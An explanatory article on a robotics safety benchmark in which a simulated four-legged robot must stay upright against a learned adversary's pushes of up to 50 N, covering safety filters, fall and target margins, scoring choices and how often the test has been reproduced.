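# Keeping a simulated four-legged robot upright under worst-case forces: a test for safe reinforcement learning

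## What is the test, and what does a reader need to know first?

In one test used in research on safe robot learning, a simulated four-legged robot must stay on its feet while a second program pushes or pulls on its body. This program, which researchers call the adversary, applies whatever force it has learned will do the most harm, up to a fixed limit. Researchers use the test to compare ways of keeping a robot safe during events its designers did not plan for in detail, such as a stumble or a tug on a cable. Legged robots suit the test because they fall easily, and a fall can break the robot or hurt someone nearby.

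The best-documented version of the test is in *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024), from a group at Princeton University and Google DeepMind. Thirty-six numbers describe the robot's physical state, and 12 motor commands control its movement. The robot must withstand forces of up to 50 newtons (N), about the weight of a five-kilogram load.

### One run from start to end

The robot starts on flat ground, on four feet, with its torso lowered. The torso, also called the base, is the rigid main body to which the legs attach. In some runs the robot only has to stay up, and in others it also has to walk. Simulated time advances in small steps. Nguyen and colleagues equate 300 steps with 3 seconds, so each step lasts a hundredth of a second.

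At every step, the robot's controller reads the robot's current state and sends a command to the motors. The adversary also reads the state and chooses how hard to push or pull, in what direction, and where on the torso. A physics simulator then calculates the robot's state a hundredth of a second later, and the cycle repeats. The adversary can therefore pull steadily while that works and reverse the pull as soon as the robot braces against it. Much of what it learns is simple. In the 2024 work, for example, the trained adversary pushed the torso further in the direction it was already tilting.

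The run stops early if the robot falls, which roughly means that some part other than a foot touches the ground. Otherwise it stops at a time limit, and a robot that is still up has survived the run. Other simulated tests of robot control use the same convention. In the walking benchmark of *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025), a run ends as a failure if the torso or any other non-foot part touches the ground, while running out of time is an ordinary cut-off. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) treats the time limit the same way in 12 tasks that include navigation as well as walking. A robot that survives the run might still have fallen if the run had been longer.

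One run is weak evidence, so experimenters repeat the test many times and report the safe rate, the share of runs that end without a failure.

### The programs involved

A physics simulator is a program that computes how bodies move and collide. Nguyen and colleagues used PyBullet, a freely available simulator, and treated it as a black box. They gave it a state, a command and a force, and it returned the next state, so their method never needs the equations inside. This made it easy to change robots. When they switched from the Spirit S40, made by Ghost Robotics, to the Go2, made by the Chinese company Unitree, they needed a new robot model in the simulator and four extra inputs for foot contact, but they kept every training setting the same.

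A policy is a rule that turns the robot's current state into an action. Some policies are written by hand, including the walking policy in the 2024 experiments, a planner that calculates where each foot should go and which joint angles will put it there. Others are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error process in which a program acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts itself to make higher-scoring actions more likely. This training can take millions of attempts, which is the main reason for doing it in simulation, where a fall does no damage.

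The adversary is also a policy, with the opposite goal. Its action is the disturbance, which in control engineering means any outside input that the robot does not choose. Here the disturbance is a force on the torso. Nguyen and colleagues use it to represent both a literal shove and the inevitable mismatch between a simulator and a real robot. If a real leg grips or bends a little differently from the simulated one, the effect on the torso may resemble a small unexpected push.

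Many of the experiments add one more program, a safety filter. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a process that monitors the robot while it runs and modifies the command when safety requires it. The task policy carries out the robot's task, such as walking to a goal. The filter lets the task policy's commands through while they are safe and can hand control to a fallback policy, whose only job is to keep the robot from falling. The adversary can attack a fallback policy alone, a task policy alone, or a task policy with a filter.

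### State, command and disturbance

Three sets of numbers specify the 2024 version.

| Input | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| State | 36 | 18 positions and angles: torso position (3), torso orientation (3), joint angles (12); and the 18 matching rates of change |
| Command | 12 | Requested change of angle for each joint, three joints per leg |
| Disturbance | 6 | Force components forwards, sideways and upwards (3); coordinates of the point where the force acts (3) |

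The count of 18 follows from the robot's build. The torso can move in three directions and turn about three axes, and each of the four legs adds three joints: one swings the leg out sideways at the hip, one swings it forwards and back, and one bends the knee. The rates matter as much as the positions, because a torso tilted ten degrees is in little danger if it is swinging back towards level, but may be impossible to keep upright if it is still rolling outwards.

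The learned policies receive only 32 of the 36 numbers. Nguyen and colleagues withhold the torso's three position coordinates and its compass heading. On flat ground, the robot's horizontal position and heading do not affect its balance. Its height does, but a robot without cameras has trouble measuring it. The Go2's feet also report whether they are touching the ground, and these four yes-or-no signals happen to bring its total back to 36 inputs. In the literature, "36-dimensional" refers to the mechanical state in the table, not to these inputs.

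The policy's 12 commands specify changes in joint angle. A simple controller at each motor converts the requested change into a turning force and subtracts a damping term that grows with the joint's speed. The policy therefore does not directly control how hard a motor works.

The 50 N limit applies to the disturbance force as a whole, not to each component. A force of 30 N forwards and 40 N sideways reaches the limit, because the two combine to 50 N by Pythagoras's theorem. In the first version of their paper, from May 2024, Nguyen and colleagues also assumed that the most harmful force is always at full strength, so the adversary chooses only its direction and position.

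The paper describes forces applied "anywhere on the robot's torso", but its specification only allows points up to 10 cm in front of or behind the torso's centre, up to 10 cm to either side, and up to 5 cm above it. The adversary therefore cannot push below the centre. The standing Go2 is 70 cm long and 31 cm wide, according to its maker's product page, Unitree's *New Creature of Embodied AI*, so the adversary cannot push at the nose or rump either.

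### How strong is a 50-newton push?

Unitree gives the Go2's mass as about 15 kg with its battery, so the robot weighs about 147 N (15 kg × 9.81 N/kg). The largest permitted force, 50 N, is 34% of that weight. For a 70 kg person, the same share would be a steady pull of about 230 N. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Specifications* lists the mass of Spot, a larger quadruped, as 33.8 kg, so 50 N would be only 15% of its weight. Scores at 50 N therefore cannot be compared between robots without correcting for size.

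The effect of a 50 N force also depends on its direction. Straight down, it is equivalent to an extra load of about 5 kg, and Unitree rates the Go2 to carry about 7 kg. If the force were sideways and nothing held the feet, it would accelerate a 15 kg body at 3.3 metres per second squared. After a quarter of a second, the robot would be sliding at 0.8 metres per second, a slow walking pace. In practice the feet grip and the legs push back, and the controller has to coordinate this in time.

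A force that acts away from the centre of the torso also twists it. The turning effect, or torque, is the force multiplied by its lever arm, the distance from the centre to the line along which the force acts. The longest lever arm the box allows runs from the centre to one of the upper corners:

√(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.05²) = 0.15 m

With the full 50 N at right angles to that line, the torque is 0.15 × 50 = 7.5 newton-metres (N·m), the most the small box allows. If the adversary could literally push "anywhere on the torso", it could push near the front end of the Go2, up to 0.35 m from the centre, and the torque could reach 17.5 N·m, more than twice as much. The permitted 7.5 N·m is also modest compared with the robot's own strength, since Unitree lists a peak of about 45 N·m for the largest joint motor.

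The torque about the torso's centre only partly determines whether a robot tips over, because a toppling robot pivots about its feet. A rough estimate treats the Go2 as a rigid statue with its feet as far apart as the robot is wide. A purely sideways push of 50 N at the full standing height of 40 cm would produce a tipping torque of 20 N·m. The statue's weight, acting 15.5 cm inside the line of the feet, would resist with about 23 N·m, so the statue would narrowly stay up. A walking robot has a smaller margin because it regularly lifts its feet and its torso is often already moving when the push arrives. Whether a robot of this size stays up under a 50 N push is therefore likely to depend more on timing and footwork than on strength, which makes 50 N a reasonable limit for a test of control.

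### Worst case and average

A robot fails a worst-case test if any permitted sequence of pushes makes it fall, however rare that sequence might be in ordinary use. A more familiar way to test balance would be to push the robot at random many times and count the falls. That estimates how often the robot would fall, on average, under the distribution of pushes the experimenter chose.

A robot that stays upright under random pushes can still fall under worst-case ones, partly because random pushes mostly cancel out. If a random test applies 50 N in a new direction every hundredth of a second, the 25 pushes in a quarter of a second typically add up to the effect of five pushes in one direction, enough to give a free 15 kg body a speed of about 0.17 metres per second. An adversary that holds one direction for the same quarter-second produces five times that speed. A random test could hold each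 push for longer, but it would still have to draw the right direction, point on the torso and moment in the stride all at once. Nguyen and colleagues point out that when disturbances are drawn at random in training, the chance of getting one close to the worst case shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions in the disturbance grows.

In their simulations, testing with random forces alone would have made one learned policy look much safer than it did under a worst-case test. With no filter around it, the policy kept the robot safe in 88% of runs when forces were drawn at random from the permitted set, but in only 37% of runs against an adversary trained to defeat it under the same force limit.

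Nguyen and colleagues defend the stricter standard by comparing robots to lifts. A lift certified for loads up to 300 kg has to carry all of them, not 95% of them, and they think robots should meet the same standard, at least where people could get hurt. "Worst" refers only to a stated set of conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain, so they argue that a robot built for the worst case need not be too timid to be useful. In the 2024 version, the domain is flat ground and forces of up to 50 N on the torso. The test doesn't cover a shove of 80 N or a patch of ice. Its severity depends on which conditions the designer includes, and a worst-case test at 10 N could easily be gentler than a random one at 200 N.

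An engineer can usually work out which load strains a lift most and hang it from the cable, but nobody can compute the exact worst sequence of forces for a walking robot whose state is described by 36 numbers. The test therefore relies on an adversary that has learned to find harmful sequences. If the robot falls, the adversary has found a permitted sequence that defeats the controller in that simulator. A robot that stays up has survived the worst sequence this adversary could find, but a better adversary might still make it fall.

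## Why did researchers adopt this task, and how widely is it reproduced?

The test combines two lines of research that began separately. In one, researchers train a simulated body against an opponent that tries to destabilize it. In the other, they calculate the states from which a machine can stay safe whatever happens within stated limits. Jaime Fernández Fisac, now at Princeton, and his co-authors gradually combined the two between 2019 and 2023, and his group applied the result to a four-legged robot in 2024. The group has reused the task several times since, with different rules each time. Researchers elsewhere also push simulated quadrupeds, but they use their own forces and scoring.

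### From a destabilising opponent to a walking robot

The first line of research goes back to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, which Lerrel Pinto and colleagues published in 2017. They trained two policies together in simulation, one to keep a body stable and one to destabilise it. In *MAGICS* (2024), Wang, Hu and colleagues credit them with pioneering the idea.

Training of this kind usually aims for a high total reward, which is not the same as safety. Wang and colleagues ran one of their own tests on Half Cheetah, a simulated animal that earns reward for running to the right while an adversary twists its paws. When the adversary tips it over, their controller rolls it back onto its feet and the run continues. Because success on this task is not a simple yes or no, they report the total reward. A real robot may not be able to get up after a fall, and running faster later would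 not make up for it.

The second line, reachability analysis, treats failure as final. It draws on the theory of differential games, which Rufus Isaacs developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s to describe contests between two players who act on the same moving system. The designer defines a margin, a number that turns negative when the machine fails. For a walking robot, it could be the height of the torso's lowest corner above some minimum. The designer then computes each state's safety value, which is the largest margin the controller can guarantee for all time against the worst permitted disturbance. A controller can guarantee safety indefinitely from a state if and only if that value is zero or more.

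The traditional way to find safety values is to lay a grid over all possible states and calculate the value at each grid point. Nguyen and colleagues put the limit of this approach at five or six state variables, since each added variable multiplies the number of grid points. With 20 points per variable, five variables need 3.2 million grid points, six need 64 million, and a robot with 36 variables would need about 7 × 10⁴⁶. Even with two points per variable, too few to distinguish a slight lean from a dangerous one, the robot would need 69 billion.

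In 2019, Fisac and colleagues replaced the grid with reinforcement learning, but first they had to change the equation. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) explains why. A learning program improves its estimates by applying an update rule repeatedly, and it settles on the right answer if each round shrinks the error. The original safety rule does not reliably do this. It sets the value of a state to the current margin or the best guaranteed value one step later, whichever is smaller. Suppose a robot is standing still with a margin of 20 cm, and its next state is the same as its present one. A value of 20 cm fits the rule, but so does any lower value, such as 5 cm, because the smaller of 20 and 5 is 5. Fisac and colleagues added a discount factor, a number slightly below one, which gives the present margin some extra weight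 at every step, so that only 20 cm fits.

Kai-Chieh Hsu, Fisac and two co-authors extended the method in 2021 to reach-avoid problems, in which a machine must get to a target without failing on the way. For a legged robot, the target can be a low stance on four feet, where staying up is comparatively easy. Their learner had no opponent. (The abbreviation RARL has two meanings in this literature: for Pinto it is robust adversarial reinforcement learning, but Nguyen and colleagues use it for reach-avoid reinforcement learning.)

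Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2023), in *ISAACS*, combined the opponent with the safety value. They trained a fallback policy alongside an opponent that searched for the worst disturbance within the designer's limits. They tested it on a simulated race car with five state variables, few enough to compute the optimal policy on a grid and compare the learned policy with it.

Nguyen and colleagues gave up that check to work on a larger system. They kept the ISAACS training scheme, changed its goal to reach-avoid, and moved from the car to a quadruped with 36 state variables, for which nobody can calculate the right answer. They also changed how the filter checks an action. The ISAACS filter allowed for every permitted disturbance at once, which made it overcautious, and it intervened about five times as often as an exact filter would have. The 2024 filter instead simulates a single contest between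 the fallback policy and the learned adversary.

In their 2026 work on control barrier functions, a type of safety filter that adjusts commands smoothly, Oh and colleagues recovered part of the lost check by testing a pendulum as well as the 36-variable quadruped. The pendulum has only two state variables, so, unlike for the quadruped, a grid can give the full set of safe states. Their learned filter came close to matching that set, which is some evidence that the method works, though on a much simpler machine.

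### Why a four-legged robot?

Researchers adopted this task mainly because of its scale. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that an accurate model of a flying drone needs 12 state variables and one of a legged robot needs 30 to 50, so a quadruped was a convincing way to show that their method no longer needed a grid.

The task also exposed a weakness in earlier safety filters for legged robots, which relied on simplified models with fewer variables. Such a model may describe the robot well near its normal gait, but a hard shove can push the robot into states where the model no longer applies. Wenhao Yu and Jie Tan of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, had also co-written a 2022 paper on a filter that used a simplified model. Nguyen and colleagues believe that theirs was the first successful safety filter on a legged robot to use the full mechanical state, and pushing the torso was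 a natural way to test whether this made a difference.

A fall is also easier to define than many other kinds of failure. A program can recognise one from a few heights or contacts, although the quadruped papers differ over which ones to check. In *Winning a Won Game*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a filter on simulated car racing as well as on a quadruped. For the racing, they had to decide how long a car must stay ahead before an overtake counts, and chose five seconds.

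Nguyen and colleagues gave the robot no camera and put no obstacles around it, because they thought a filter using only the robot's own state would make the simplest and clearest demonstration. This also means other laboratories have less to reproduce.

The materials are easy to get. PyBullet is free, the robots' makers supply the model files needed to simulate them, Nguyen and colleagues released their own software, and the Go2 is sold to the public. Researchers can also reproduce the simulated push cheaply on a real robot by pulling it with a rope and reading the force from a gauge, whereas an equivalent experiment on a real car would involve trying to make it crash.

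Nguyen and colleagues call quadrupeds "an informative platform" and stress that their method applies to other robots. The benchmark they propose is a testing procedure rather than a standard task. The tester trains a new adversary specifically to defeat a finished controller, then counts how often the controller fails. They describe this as "a more demanding safety benchmark" than random forces, and the same procedure would work on a drone or a car.

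### Who has repeated the set-up?

Four papers, all from Fisac's group and its collaborators, train a quadruped's controller or filter against a learned adversary that applies force to the torso. The closest comparison from outside the group is *SAC-Loco* (2025), by Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues at the National University of Singapore and Sun Yat-sen University in China. They push the same model of robot, but draw the forces at random or take them from a fixed list. MuJoCo and Isaac Gym, in the table, are physics simulators like PyBullet.

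| Authors and year | Robot | Simulator | Force limit | Who chooses the force | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2024 | Spirit S40 and Go2 | PyBullet | 50 N | Learned adversary; random draws for comparison | Walking; also the fallback policy alone |
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | Go2 | PyBullet | 50 N in training | Learned adversary in training; a person with a rope in the test | Locomotion |
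| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Go2 | Isaac Gym | 700 N along each horizontal axis in training; 600 N in the main test | Random draws in training; a fixed list in the main test | Walking at a commanded speed |
| Oh and colleagues, 2026 (barrier functions) | Go2 | MuJoCo | 50 N | Learned adversary | Walking |
| Oh and colleagues, 2026 (gap jump) | Go2 | MuJoCo | 30 N | Learned adversary | Jumping a 25 cm gap |

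The Go2 is the only item common to all five rows. Among the follow-ups, Wang and colleagues stayed closest to the 2024 version. They used the same simulator, force limit and network design, and they refer readers to the 2024 paper for the robot's model and the definition of safety. But they wanted to compare two training methods on a physical robot, so they tested them by having a person pull on a rope. They report no score for the quadruped against a simulated adversary, so there is nothing to compare with the 2024 simulated results.

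Oh and colleagues kept the 50 N force limit in their 2026 walking test, but moved the robot to the MuJoCo simulator and replaced the handwritten gait planner with a controller that steers towards a point ahead. They also let the adversary push at any point on the torso. If this is literally true, the same 50 N could twist the robot more than twice as hard as in 2024, when the adversary could push only within a small box. Without a filter, the walking policy survived 0% of runs in the 2024 test and 16% in the 2026 test. These figures don't show which test's policy balances better, because the simulators and adversaries also differed.

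The gap-jumping version differs more from the original task. Oh and colleagues lowered the force limit to 30 N and gave the robot a scan of 187 ground heights and a short history of its own movements. The robot has to cross the gap, land and then stay safe, so it would fail if it stood at the edge until time ran out, even though that would pass a balance test.

Zhang and colleagues were working on a different problem. They wanted a robot that gives way to a pull by an adjustable amount and recovers if the pull becomes dangerous. They train it with much larger forces, which can reach 700 N along each horizontal axis, nearly five times the Go2's weight. Each push lasts between half a second and three seconds. They also apply separate torques of up to 50 N·m about each horizontal axis, while the 2024 adversary could produce at most 7.5 N·m. In addition, they vary the robot's mass by 15% either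 way and change the friction of the ground. Nguyen and colleagues keep the simulator's settings fixed and use the adversary's force to represent modeling errors, such as errors in mass or friction.

In their main safety test, Zhang and colleagues ran 2,304 different pushes (12 force levels × 16 directions × 12 durations) 30 times each. The weakest was 50 N, which is also the strongest push the Princeton adversary is allowed to use. When discussing earlier work, Zhang and colleagues class disturbances below 50 N as small.

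A 600 N test is not necessarily 12 times as hard as a 50 N one. Unlike the learned adversary's pushes, pushes from a list don't depend on what the robot is doing, and a robot that steps along with them may recover. The two kinds of test probably reveal different weaknesses, but neither group reports running its controller on the other's test.

Researchers who use random or scheduled forces do not seem to share a standard test either. To compare their controller fairly with two recent ones from other teams, HAC-Loco and FACET, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt both and used their own disturbance settings. If all three teams had already used the same public test, comparing published scores might have been enough.

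### Does any version only require standing?

The 2024 paper includes such a test as part of a larger experiment. In simulation, Nguyen and colleagues let an adversary attack the fallback policy alone, with no walking task, from the same 1,000 starting states they used for the walking robot. They also pulled on the physical S40, first while the fallback policy controlled it and then while a simple controller held it in a fixed pose.

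None of the five papers makes standing its main task. One reason may be that a test that only required standing might not distinguish a sophisticated learned controller from a crude one. In the physical experiment, Nguyen and colleagues judged the fixed pose and the learned fallback policy about equally robust to pulling. Walking is harder because the robot keeps lifting its feet and a filter has to recognise danger early enough to take over.

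### How independent are the repeats?

Duy Nguyen and Fisac are authors of all four papers that use a learned adversary, and Haimin Hu is an author of three. Two of the four list a second university, Johns Hopkins, but Hu now works there after leaving Princeton. Three of the four acknowledge funding from Learning Introspective Control, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA.

The record therefore consists of one original paper and three follow-ups by overlapping authors. Zhang and colleagues are independent, but they did not set out to repeat the experiment and do not cite the Princeton work. None of these papers is an independent reproduction. Independent reproductions may exist elsewhere, but these papers do not support the claim that the task is widely reproduced.

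Because the papers have overlapping authors, a mistake in shared code or an assumption that everyone in the group takes for granted can pass unnoticed from one paper to the next, though this does not mean the results are wrong. The change from PyBullet to MuJoCo gives some protection, because an effect that depended on a quirk of one simulator might have disappeared in the other. The physical experiments give more protection. An outside group that rebuilt the 2024 test from its written description would provide an independent check and show whether the description is complete.

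For now, only one circle of researchers uses the task repeatedly. It is not a standard test, because the simulator, force limit, adversary and definition of failure have all changed between papers.

### What would make it a standard?

Safety-Gymnasium, a public collection of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning, gives each task a name and a version number, so two laboratories that use the same version work under the same rules. The software reports a safety cost at every step, separately from the reward. The collection was still in use in October 2026, when Rao, Fisac and colleagues reported tests under adversarial disturbances on tasks from Safety-Gymnasium and the more general Gymnasium suite. Researchers have to supply the adversary themselves and decide how strong to make it.

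Besides the robot and the 50 N limit, a versioned quadruped task would have to specify the simulator and its version, the ground friction, the motor settings, the starting states and the length of a run. It would also need one rule for where on the torso the force may act and one for what counts as a fall. Programming this is probably not the main obstacle, because the 2024 code is public, and Oh and colleagues used the AI tools Claude and Codex to write code for their 2026 gap-jumping and racing experiments.

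The adversary is harder to standardise. If each laboratory trains its own, a high score may only mean that its adversary was weak. Developers can tune their controllers to beat a frozen adversary that everyone shares, but they then learn little about how those controllers handle others. A sensible standard would probably include both a published set of frozen adversaries and a recipe, with a fixed training budget, for producing a new one against each controller.

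The 2024 results support including the published set. Nguyen and colleagues trained a separate adversary against each of four controllers, then tested every adversary on every controller. The adversary trained against their gameplay filter was more effective against the fallback policy and a rival filter than the adversaries trained to defeat those two. A laboratory that tested its controller only against its own adversary could therefore miss attacks that someone else had already found. Wang and colleagues used the same procedure for their simulated pendulum, so the group already has a method that others could adopt.

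The fixed list that Zhang and colleagues used would make a low-effort first stage of testing. Another team can recreate its 2,304 combinations of force, direction and duration from a few lines of text, without a copy of anyone's neural network. Controllers that pass would still have to be tested against an adversary that reacts, which is hardly necessary for those that fail.

A common score would also need an agreed unit. Zhang and colleagues count the share of pushes that a robot survives, while Nguyen and colleagues count the share of whole runs. If a robot survives 99% of pushes and each run contains four, as in Zhang and colleagues' training, it survives only about 96% of runs, assuming the outcomes are independent. The number of runs matters too. The 2026 walking test used 50, while the 2024 simulations used 1,000 for each pairing of controller and adversary. With 50 runs, one extra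 fall lowers the score by two percentage points, which could reverse the order of two good controllers.

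## What counts as a fall, and what counts as success?

Checking whether any part other than a foot has touched the ground gives only a yes or no. A learning program benefits from more detail, which lets it tell a near miss from a comfortable stance. Nguyen and colleagues tried training with a signal of +1 for a stable stance, −1 for a fall and 0 for everything else, and their learners needed more attempts to become robust. Their own method uses two margins. The failure margin turns negative when the robot falls, and the target margin rises to zero or more when the robot reaches a stable stance.

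### The failure margin

The failure margin depends on the heights of 12 points: the eight corners of a box drawn tightly around the torso, and the four knees.

failure margin = the smaller of (lowest torso corner − 0.10 m) and (lowest knee − 0.05 m)

The failure set contains every state in which this number is below zero. The rule is a little stricter than a test for contact, since a torso corner 9 cm above the ground counts as a fall. It misses very little on flat ground, because neither the torso nor a shin can hit the ground without breaking the rule first. The lowest point of a box is always one of its corners, and the lowest point of a straight shin is at the knee or the foot. On rough ground, a rock could touch the belly between the corners without breaking the rule. The margin also does not measure how hard the robot lands.

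### The target margin

The target set is a collection of low, calm stances on four feet. A state belongs to it if the robot meets four kinds of limit:

- it turns at no more than 10° per second about any axis
- it moves at no more than 0.2 metres per second along any axis
- its highest torso corner is no more than 0.40 m above the ground
- its highest foot is no more than 0.05 m above the ground

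The target margin is the smallest amount by which the robot stays within any of these limits, and it is negative if the robot breaks one. Nguyen and colleagues chose the limits by experiment, so that a simple controller holding the legs in position could keep the robot stable. It remains an assumption that the controller will keep the robot safe within these limits, because the margin cannot show this.

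None of the four limits applies directly to tilt or the distance between the feet, although the height limits restrict tilt indirectly. A robot lying motionless on its belly with its feet on the ground would meet all four. The failure margin rules that posture out, so a program has to check both numbers.

Many ordinary states are in neither set. A robot that walks faster than 0.2 metres per second, or lifts a foot 8 cm, is outside the target set but has not fallen.

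### Both margins for one posture

Suppose a robot has just absorbed a push and is settling into a crouch. The measurements below are invented.

| Measurement | Value | Limit | Room to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest torso corner | 0.22 m | at least 0.10 m | 0.12 m |
| Lowest knee | 0.12 m | at least 0.05 m | 0.07 m |
| Highest torso corner | 0.36 m | at most 0.40 m | 0.04 m |
| Highest foot | 0.02 m | at most 0.05 m | 0.03 m |
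| Fastest movement along any axis | 0.10 m/s | at most 0.20 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| Fastest turn about any axis | 9°/s | at most 10°/s | 1°/s |

The first two rows give a failure margin of 0.07 m, so the robot has not fallen. The other four give the target margin. The smallest of these is 0.03, from the foot, so the robot is in the target set.

That calculation compares metres with metres per second and degrees per second, so the result depends on the units. If the program measures turning in radians per second, one degree per second becomes about 0.017, which is now the smallest number, and the target margin drops from 0.03 to 0.017. The robot is in the target set either way, because changing units cannot change a number's sign. But a learner trained to raise the margin would mainly work on lowering the foot if turning is measured in degrees, and on stopping the turn if it is measured in radians.

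The choice of scale also limits how large the target margin can be. A foot on the ground has only 0.05 m to spare, so even a perfectly still robot cannot have a target margin above 0.05. In their 2026 gap-jumping paper, Oh and colleagues normalise (rescale) each term of their failure margin before taking the smallest. This removes the mismatch in units, but the designer still has to decide how many degrees of tilt are as bad as a centimetre of lost height.

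### Three goals for a run

A designer can use these two margins to set three goals. The simplest is the avoid-only goal, which requires that the failure margin never drop below zero. A robot meets this goal as long as it stays up, whatever else it does.

The reach-avoid goal requires the robot to enter the target set without falling on the way. Nguyen and colleagues score it with one formula:

outcome = the largest value, over all moments t in the run, of the smaller of (target margin at t) and (lowest failure margin up to t)

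The score at each moment is the smaller of the target margin at that moment and the worst failure margin so far. The outcome is the highest of these scores, and the robot succeeds if it is zero or more. Every score after a fall is negative, so the robot cannot make up for a fall by getting up again.

The third goal, strict reach-avoid-stay, comes from the gap-jumping paper. The robot must reach the target safely and then never leave it. Ordinary reach-avoid-stay allows the robot to enter and leave the target several times before it stays there permanently.

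Four invented three-second runs, all starting mid-stride, show how the goals differ. "Pass" means the robot met the goal as far as anyone can tell in three seconds.

| What the robot does | Avoid-only | Reach-avoid | Strict reach-avoid-stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps about until time runs out, without falling or settling | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Settles after 1 s, then topples at 2 s | Fail | Pass | Fail |
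| Settles after 1 s, lifts a foot 8 cm to brace itself, then settles again | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Settles after 1 s and stays there | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The second run counts as a success under the reach-avoid goal, even though the robot falls. If the target margin was 0.02 at one second and the failure margin had never been below 0.06, the outcome is 0.02, and the fall a second later cannot reduce it. Nguyen and colleagues accept this because they assume that once the robot reaches the target set, the simple controller takes over and keeps it safe indefinitely. Reaching the target is then enough to establish permanent safety, and a program can check in a finite time whether the robot has reached it. If the assumption is wrong, a robot can pass the test and then fall.

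The avoid-only goal has a worse problem when a program can simulate only a short time ahead. Suppose a safety filter simulates the next tenth of a second and approves any command that does not lead to a fall within it. A freely falling body drops only 5 cm in that time. If the robot's legs gave way while the lowest corner of its torso was 30 cm above the ground, the corner would still be at 25 cm when the simulation ended, and the filter would approve the command.

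Nguyen and colleagues found this effect in simulation. When they shortened the look-ahead, an avoid-only filter allowed more falls than the walking policy had without any filter. A reach-avoid filter kept every run safe even with a look-ahead of ten steps (a tenth of a second), but it intervened more often because the simulated robot rarely had time to settle within that time. They prefer a filter that errs by intervening too often, because nobody knows in advance how far ahead a filter must look.

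Strict reach-avoid-stay suits tasks the robot should not have to repeat. For example, a robot that has jumped a gap should not drop back into it. Oh and colleagues give the example of a racing car that overtakes and then loses its lead. The goal seems too strict for plain balancing, because the third robot in the table fails for taking a bracing step, which is often the right response to a push.

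### How the definition of a fall has changed

In their 2026 paper on control barrier functions, Oh and colleagues keep the 0.10 m limit for the torso corners but drop the knee condition. A robot that sinks onto its knees with its torso horizontal at a height of 0.15 m fails under the 2024 rule but survives under this one. For the same runs, dropping a condition can only raise the safe rate or leave it unchanged.

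The gap-jumping paper uses three measures to define a fall: the torso's clearance above the ground directly beneath it, the tilt of the body, and the force of any contact on parts other than the feet. Measuring clearance from the ground directly below makes sense when the floor has a hole in it. A robot that is leaning badly can fail on tilt even if only its feet have touched anything, while a light scrape of the knee could be allowed under the force measure. The paper gives no limits for the three measures, so it is unclear how light the scrape would have to be.

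*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition of failure. Its Go2 robots play a touchdown game on a field of 5.2 by 3 metres, in which each robot tries to reach the far end before its opponent reaches the other. A robot fails if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. When two robots collide, the one that was closing in faster is counted as the cause. The work comes from the same circle at Princeton and Johns Hopkins, so even one group can use "safe" to mean quite different things.

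### What the scores leave out

The safe rate measures only whether the robot fell. A robot that falls at the first touch counts the same as one that survives ten pulls before falling, and a robot that barely wobbles counts the same as one that comes within a millimetre of failing.

In their rope tests on the physical Spirit S40, Nguyen and colleagues also counted the attacks the robot withstood. They define an attack as a period of pulling at 10 N or more, and count two pulls as separate attacks only if they are at least a second apart. With their filter on, the robot finished 7 of 10 runs without a fall, a safe rate of 70%, but it withstood 53 of 56 attacks, or 95%.

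Both figures come from the same three falls. A run ends when the robot falls, so each failed run contains exactly one failed attack, and the second figure depends heavily on how many attacks the experimenter fits into a run. Without a filter, the robot fell in all 10 runs but still withstood 6 of 16 attacks, or 38%. An experimenter could raise that percentage without changing the robot by adding a few gentle pulls at the start of every run. The count is still useful for seeing which pulls cause falls, if readers also see how strong the pulls were.

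In the gap-jumping experiment, the crossing rate is the share of runs in which the robot reaches the far side, even if it then crashes. The success rate counts only runs in which it crosses, lands safely and remains safe until the end. With a filter trained on the reach-avoid goal, the robot crossed in 87.4% of 1,000 simulated runs but succeeded in only 63.3%, so in about 24% of runs it crossed but fell. The success rate alone would not show whether failures came from jumping or landing. The success criterion is also slightly easier to meet than the goal it represents, because no experiment can check that a robot stays safe for ever.

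Experimenters also measure how much a filter interferes. Nguyen and colleagues report the share of time steps in which the filter takes over. In the successful rope-test runs, their filter took over in 17% of steps, compared with 10% for another filter that relied on a learned estimate of the safety value. But the robot fell in six runs out of ten with the other filter, and in three out of ten with theirs. A filter that never takes over would score zero, so a low share is good only if the robot also stays up.

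Counting interventions works for a filter that either accepts a command or replaces it. The filter in the barrier-function paper can adjust every command slightly, so Oh and colleagues measure the size of the change instead. They sum the squared differences between the requested and actual commands for the 12 joints. A change of 0.1 at every joint gives 0.12, and a change of 0.35 at a single joint gives almost the same total. The first might lower the whole body slightly and the second might make the robot kick, so the total is only a rough guide to how much the robot's behaviour changes.

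Time to goal is a more direct measure, but it covers only the robots that arrive. On irregular ground, the S40 took 41 seconds on average with the filter and 16 seconds without it. All ten filtered runs were safe, compared with five of the ten unfiltered ones. The added safety might justify the longer journey on a building site but not in a race.

### Run length and starting states

A safe rate means little without the length of the run. A robot with a constant 1% chance of falling each second would survive 97% of 3-second runs, 82% of 20-second runs and 0.2% of 10-minute runs. Real chances are not constant, since a robot may be safe once it has settled, and a capable adversary may topple a weak controller almost at once.

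Test lengths vary widely. *SafeMind* (Zhang, Shu and Mo, 2026; a different team from the one behind *SAC-Loco*) used 20-second simulated episodes, each over several kinds of ground, and trials of up to 600 seconds to look for slow deterioration. It included pushes of 20 N up to the Princeton limit of 50 N, but no adversary chose them, and it reports a rate of safety violations instead of a safe rate. Its results are therefore not comparable with the 2024 ones, despite the similar forces.

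When the robot has to reach something, the time limit also determines what counts as success. In Wang and colleagues' simulated pendulum task, the controller has to swing the pendulum upright while more than five seconds remain, then keep it within 10° of vertical. A controller that gets it upright with four seconds left fails even if the pendulum stays upright afterwards, although the same swing would have succeeded in a longer run.

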